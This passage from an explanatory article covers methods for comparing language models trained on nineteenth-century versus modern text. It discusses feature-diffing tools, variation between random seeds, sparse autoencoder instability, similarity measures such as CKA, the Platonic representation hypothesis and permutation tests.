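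Tjuatja and Neubig compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular speech, including, in the OLMo comparison, misspellings in old or informal texts such as "wood" for "would". Their method also found differences between models with almost the same average performance, for example in how well the models predicted formatting and certain grammatical constructions.

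BehaviorBox suits A and B in some ways, because it needs no common coordinates and works on whole words even if the tokenizers differ. But its first results would probably be mostly old spellings, page headings and scanning errors, since a model trained on old print predicts these best. Modernising the spelling of the test text would remove some of them, but would put A at a disadvantage. Longformer is a modern model, so it may group nineteenth-century medical terms poorly. A group such as "explanations of fever after a mention of marshes" would still be a useful lead, which the researcher could turn into questions and paraphrases.

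### A difference has to occur in the text

Neither method can find a difference in a subject that its text doesn't cover. Jiralerspong and Bricken's web pages and chatbot conversations produced features about politics, safety and the assistants' own identity. The same text would be a poor choice for comparing A and B because it rarely mentions miasmas. A dictionary feature for a subject that occurs on only a handful of pages reduces the total error so little that training will use its slot in the dictionary for something else.

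Training the crosscoder on text from only one of the two corpora creates a different problem. On modern pages about malaria, B would process "Plasmodium" as a familiar word, while A would process it as a string of unfamiliar pieces. The crosscoder might then learn a feature exclusive to B for parasites and one exclusive to A for strange words. These features would reflect real differences between the models, but not a disagreement. If the text came only from old medical journals, the crosscoder would capture little of what B learned from later text.

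Researchers can reasonably start with an equal mixture of both corpora and record where each feature is active. The most informative passages are probably those on subjects that both corpora discuss in similar words, such as nursing, diet, drainage and the weather. If an exclusive feature is active on such passages from both periods, unfamiliar vocabulary is less likely to be the reason. Researchers can add more of these passages to the mixture, but they would again be choosing which subjects deserve attention.

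Interpretation narrows the search further. Claude was instructed to flag features in Llama and Qwen that involved harmful or concerning content, so it would not have flagged a harmless difference in how the models explain tides. The list of concerns included medical misinformation, so Claude might have flagged a feature of A's for marsh air. But it would have judged by today's medical standards and passed over a feature of B's for mosquito-borne disease as ordinary knowledge. For A and B, it would be better to describe the features without judging harm, then examine a random sample of those that only one model seems to have.

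## How much do models differ when their training text is the same?

A difference between models A and B is evidence about their corpora only if it is larger than the usual difference between two models trained on the same corpus. A random number called the seed sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it reads its training text, so two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights and sometimes give different answers. If three copies of A with different seeds gave the miasma claim calibrated scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a score of 0.2 from B would be very weak evidence that the difference came from the corpora.

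### Fifty runs on one corpus

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models vary between random seeds. The study added 45 training runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Every model learned from the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

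$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa between seeds was only about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent of the questions. They would differ on the other 37.5 per cent even if their total scores were identical.

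A 13-billion-parameter model would probably vary less on facts it has learned well, since many of these small models' answers must have been close to guesses. But high agreement doesn't prove that models have learned the facts. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models from all the seeds were then giving the same wrong answers.

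Probe scores varied less between seeds than answers did. The researchers fitted probes for seven properties, such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and the scores were similar across seeds, which shows that the information was about equally readable in each run. Each model had its own probes, so the results don't show whether a probe fitted to one seed would work on another. None of the probes was a truth probe, so it is unknown how much a score for the miasma claim would vary between seeds. The models are public, so somebody could measure this, at least for facts simple enough for a small model to learn.

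Training went badly wrong in two of the ten runs at the largest size, with sudden jumps in loss and lower accuracy. Statistics of their weights diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. A developer who trains only one model on old text could notice a jump in loss, but would have no other runs to compare its weights with. If A were such a run, its odd answers about malaria might come from the failed training rather than from its nineteenth-century text.

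### The dictionary has a seed too

Comparing features adds another source of randomness, because the sparse autoencoder that finds them also starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Both trained on the same activations from Pythia 160M in the same order, and each learned 32,768 features.

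A program then paired the features of the two dictionaries so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features met this standard. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent did. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

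Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. So if separate dictionaries for A and B contain a marsh-air feature only for A, B may still have the feature and only its dictionary may lack it. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on feature activity had more features in common across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features active, and longer training also increased the overlap. A crosscoder avoids the need to match two dictionaries but is still trained from a particular seed, so it was worth checking that Qwen's feature for Chinese government positions reappeared in all three runs.

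Different language models have some features in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared two Pythia models of different sizes and two generations of Google's Gemma. They paired features that were active on the same words, then tested whether the paired features had similar relations to one another in both models. Almost every comparison outside the first layer scored higher than random pairings, with p-values of 0.01 or less on the main measure.

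This is good evidence that the two models share some features, but it is less useful as a baseline. The researchers first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and spaces and kept only pairs with a shared keyword among their most activating words, which raised the scores. Random pairing is also an easier standard to beat than a comparison between two copies of one model trained with different seeds.

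### Two measures of overall similarity

Instead of matching features, one can compare all the activations at once. Suppose both models read the same $n$ texts. Let $X$ be a table with one row of activations per text from the first model, and $Y$ the same for the second, after subtracting each column's average. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

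where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula amounts to listing how similar each pair of texts is in each model and then comparing the two lists. A score of 1 means the lists are proportional. CKA ignores rotations and overall scale, so it needs no common coordinates and suits models trained separately.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a looser measure. For each text $i$, let $P_i$ be the set of $k$ texts whose activations are closest to its own in the first model, and $Q_i$ the same set for the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

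$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |P_i \cap Q_i|$$

If six of a text's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that text contributes 0.6. This measure does not capture how far away the neighbours are or how the more distant texts are arranged.

Both scores can be high even when two models represent different statements as true. In a made-up example, each model's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. One represents a statement's subject and has a variance of 9, and the other represents whether the statement is true and has a variance of 1. The subject coordinates are identical in the two models, but the truth coordinates are unrelated. CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, because the subject accounts for most of the variation. If the second model's truth values were instead the reverse of the first's, CKA would be exactly 1, because reflecting a coordinate doesn't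 change CKA.

Comparing nearest neighbours can miss the same disagreement. "Bad air causes malaria" may be close to sentences about marshes, agues and vapours in both A and B, although only A accepts it. Even if the claim had entirely different neighbours in the two models, it would hardly change the average, because it would be one text among perhaps a thousand.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 assistants from several model families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between two models was high even when they gave different answers (0.951, compared with 0.906 when they gave the same answer). Untrained networks were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can come largely from architecture and from reading the same input.

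The gap between 0.906 and 0.951 may partly be an artefact, because CKA's chance level is higher with fewer texts and the two groups of problems may have differed in size. If activations of width 4,096 were random noise, CKA on 800 texts would average about 4,096 / (4,096 + 800), or 0.84. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower than this but still above zero.

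Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling which text's activations in one model go with which text's in the other. The scores after many shuffles show what chance produces. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

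A raw CKA of 0.88 with a threshold of 0.84 is rescaled to (0.88 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.25. Researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers have to repeat that search after every shuffle, because deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score by luck. Nearest-neighbour overlap needs less correction, because with ten neighbours and 1,024 texts the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, about 1 per cent, regardless of the width of the activations.

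### Do capable models converge?

If all good models ended up with the same picture of the world, random seeds would matter less as models improved, and perhaps training corpora would too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are the shadows in this analogy, and a model that predicts enough of them has to represent the things that produce them.

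Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar nearest neighbours. They then gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions agreed with a vision model's neighbours for the pictures. They suggest that few representations can serve many tasks, and that larger models are more likely to learn them.

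Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models using their correction. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

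*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA differs from nearest neighbours in using distances as well as in being global. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the items into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that both models share. By this measure, agreement still rose with ability after the correction. The rise flattened when the link lengths also had to match, and the same happened with nearest neighbours when distances had to match. On this evidence, models become more alike in which things they treat as related, globally as well as locally, but much less so in how closely they relate them.

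*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the criteria by how much agreement they require. The hypothesis is that models agree at the strictest end of this ranking, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the least strict end. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that similar internal structures might reflect shared spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

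That last objection matters for old corpora. If ten models trained on text from before 1880 all placed fever next to foul air, they would have converged on what physicians wrote. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that different views of the world may capture different information, as touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, which may keep representations from becoming identical. The old records mostly left out mosquitoes, so more capable models trained on them would not necessarily converge with B.

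Numbers are the clearest case of a shared representation. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared the input vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. In all of them, the values in the vectors for numbers rose and fell in regular cycles as the number increased. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in every model. The same tests on a random sample of other word pieces did not show this agreement.

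A model trained on old text might well develop the same waves, because people counted the same way in 1850. Numbers could therefore help check a linear map between A and B, though a map that works for numbers could still fail for diseases.

### Signal, bias and noise

Why do models agree so well about some things and so poorly about others? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, three researchers at MIT, divide a representation into signal, bias and noise. They write the activation of a model $f$ for an object $X$ as

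$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X)) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the object has. For the Golden Gate Bridge, "tourist attraction" and "transport" would both be 1. This list is the signal and is the same for every model. $M(X)$ measures how strongly a model represents each attribute, and $A$ contains the attributes' directions in activation space. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies $M(X)$ and $Z(X)$ entry by entry. $M(X)$ and $A$ are the bias, and they differ between models because of their architecture and training. The remainder, $\eta$, is noise that comes from learning on a limited amount of data.

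The researchers tested each part on models with up to 4 billion parameters. For signal, they extracted sparse features. Nearest neighbours computed from these features usually agreed more across models than those computed from raw activations, especially between text models and image models. For bias, they subtracted each model's average activation and rescaled the result, which increased agreement for every pair of models. This correction takes so little compute that any comparison of A and B should include it, though it removes only the simplest kind of bias.

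To study noise, the researchers took common English words in order of frequency and measured neighbour overlap in groups of 500. Language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones. Agreement fell roughly linearly as $1/\sqrt{f}$ increased, where $f$ is the word's frequency. Sampling error also scales with $1/\sqrt{f}$, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. The pattern remained when they used only words that were a single token in every model, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

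Apparent disagreement about rarely mentioned things may therefore be noise. If A's corpus contains "ague" a million times and "mosquito" ten thousand times, A's representation of mosquitoes would be ten times as noisy as its representation of agues, and a gap between A and B on mosquitoes would be weaker evidence than an equal gap on agues. This is inconvenient because the claims on which two periods disagree often hardly appear in the texts of one of them.

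However, the experiment can't show that all of this disagreement is noise. The paired models had generally learned from different text, and their corpora may differ more in how they use rare words. Bangachev and colleagues also took the word frequencies from a general list, not from each model's corpus. Running their test on two seeds of one model would separate noise from differences in the text. If the seeds agree about "mosquito" nearly as well as about "ague", a disagreement between A and B about mosquitoes is more likely to come from the text.

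### Counting models, not questions

Suppose model A endorses bad air as a cause in 600 of 1,000 questions about fever, and model B, trained on a different corpus, does so in 200. A standard test that treats the answers as independent gives a tiny p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work). This is strong evidence that the two models differ. But in a test of whether the corpora make models differ, each trained model counts as one observation, so there is only one per corpus. Training A again with another random seed could shift hundreds of its answers together, and asking the same two models 10,000 questions would not reveal this.

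A permutation test accounts for this. The researcher trains several models on each corpus, gives each model one score for the claim, and computes the difference between the two corpora's average scores. If the corpus had no effect on the scores, every way of assigning the labels "old" and "modern" to the models would have been equally likely. The p-value is the share of all assignments that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

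For instance, three models trained on old text score 0.82, 0.74 and 0.69, and three trained on modern text score 0.31, 0.22 and 0.16. The averages are 0.75 and 0.23, so the difference is 0.52. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six models to label "old". Only the real labels and their reverse give a difference of at least 0.52 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This misses the customary threshold of 0.05, even though the two groups' scores don't overlap.

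| Models per corpus | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With one model per corpus, as with talkie and its twin, the p-value is always 1, so the test is useless. With five per corpus, the p-value can be low even if the two groups' scores overlap slightly. If the lowest-scoring old model fell just below the highest-scoring modern one, and all the others were in the expected order, the p-value would be 4/252, or about 0.016.

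Testing many claims requires more models. A common correction for 20 claims divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, giving 0.0025. Six models per corpus are barely enough to reach that threshold, and five are too few. Researchers with only five models per corpus should choose one claim in advance or combine several into a single score.

Gröger and colleagues also use a permutation test, but they shuffle texts rather than models. Their test checks whether two models' activations are related at all, and it can't replace a second training run, however many shuffles they use.

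### Cheaper substitutes

Few groups can train ten models with 13 billion parameters, so the obvious alternative is to train small ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores changed in very similar ways during training at all five sizes they tested. But both of their failed runs were at the largest size, so training ten seeds of a smaller model would not have revealed them. All the models also did no better than guessing on the harder tests, and a model too small to learn what its corpus says about malaria can't be used to measure how much that belief varies between seeds.

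Another option is to finetune one checkpoint several times, changing the order of the documents each time. This suits experiments with synthetic documents, where finetuning is the treatment. For models trained from scratch, it misses the variation that comes from the initial weights and earlier training, so it probably underestimates how much models differ by chance. Comparing saved checkpoints from a single run has the same problem. In *PolyPythias*, a model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers until training ended, while agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5.

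Another method is to split a corpus at random and train a model on each half. This shows how much the results depend on which documents a model happened to read. Changing the seed can't show this, because every model still reads the same documents. The drawback of splitting is that each half contains only half as many mentions of any subject. If noise follows the square-root pattern, it would be about 1.4 times as large as with the full corpus, so the split would exaggerate the variation. A random split also gives both halves the same mixture of journals and libraries, so it can't show what would have changed if a different library had preserved the books.
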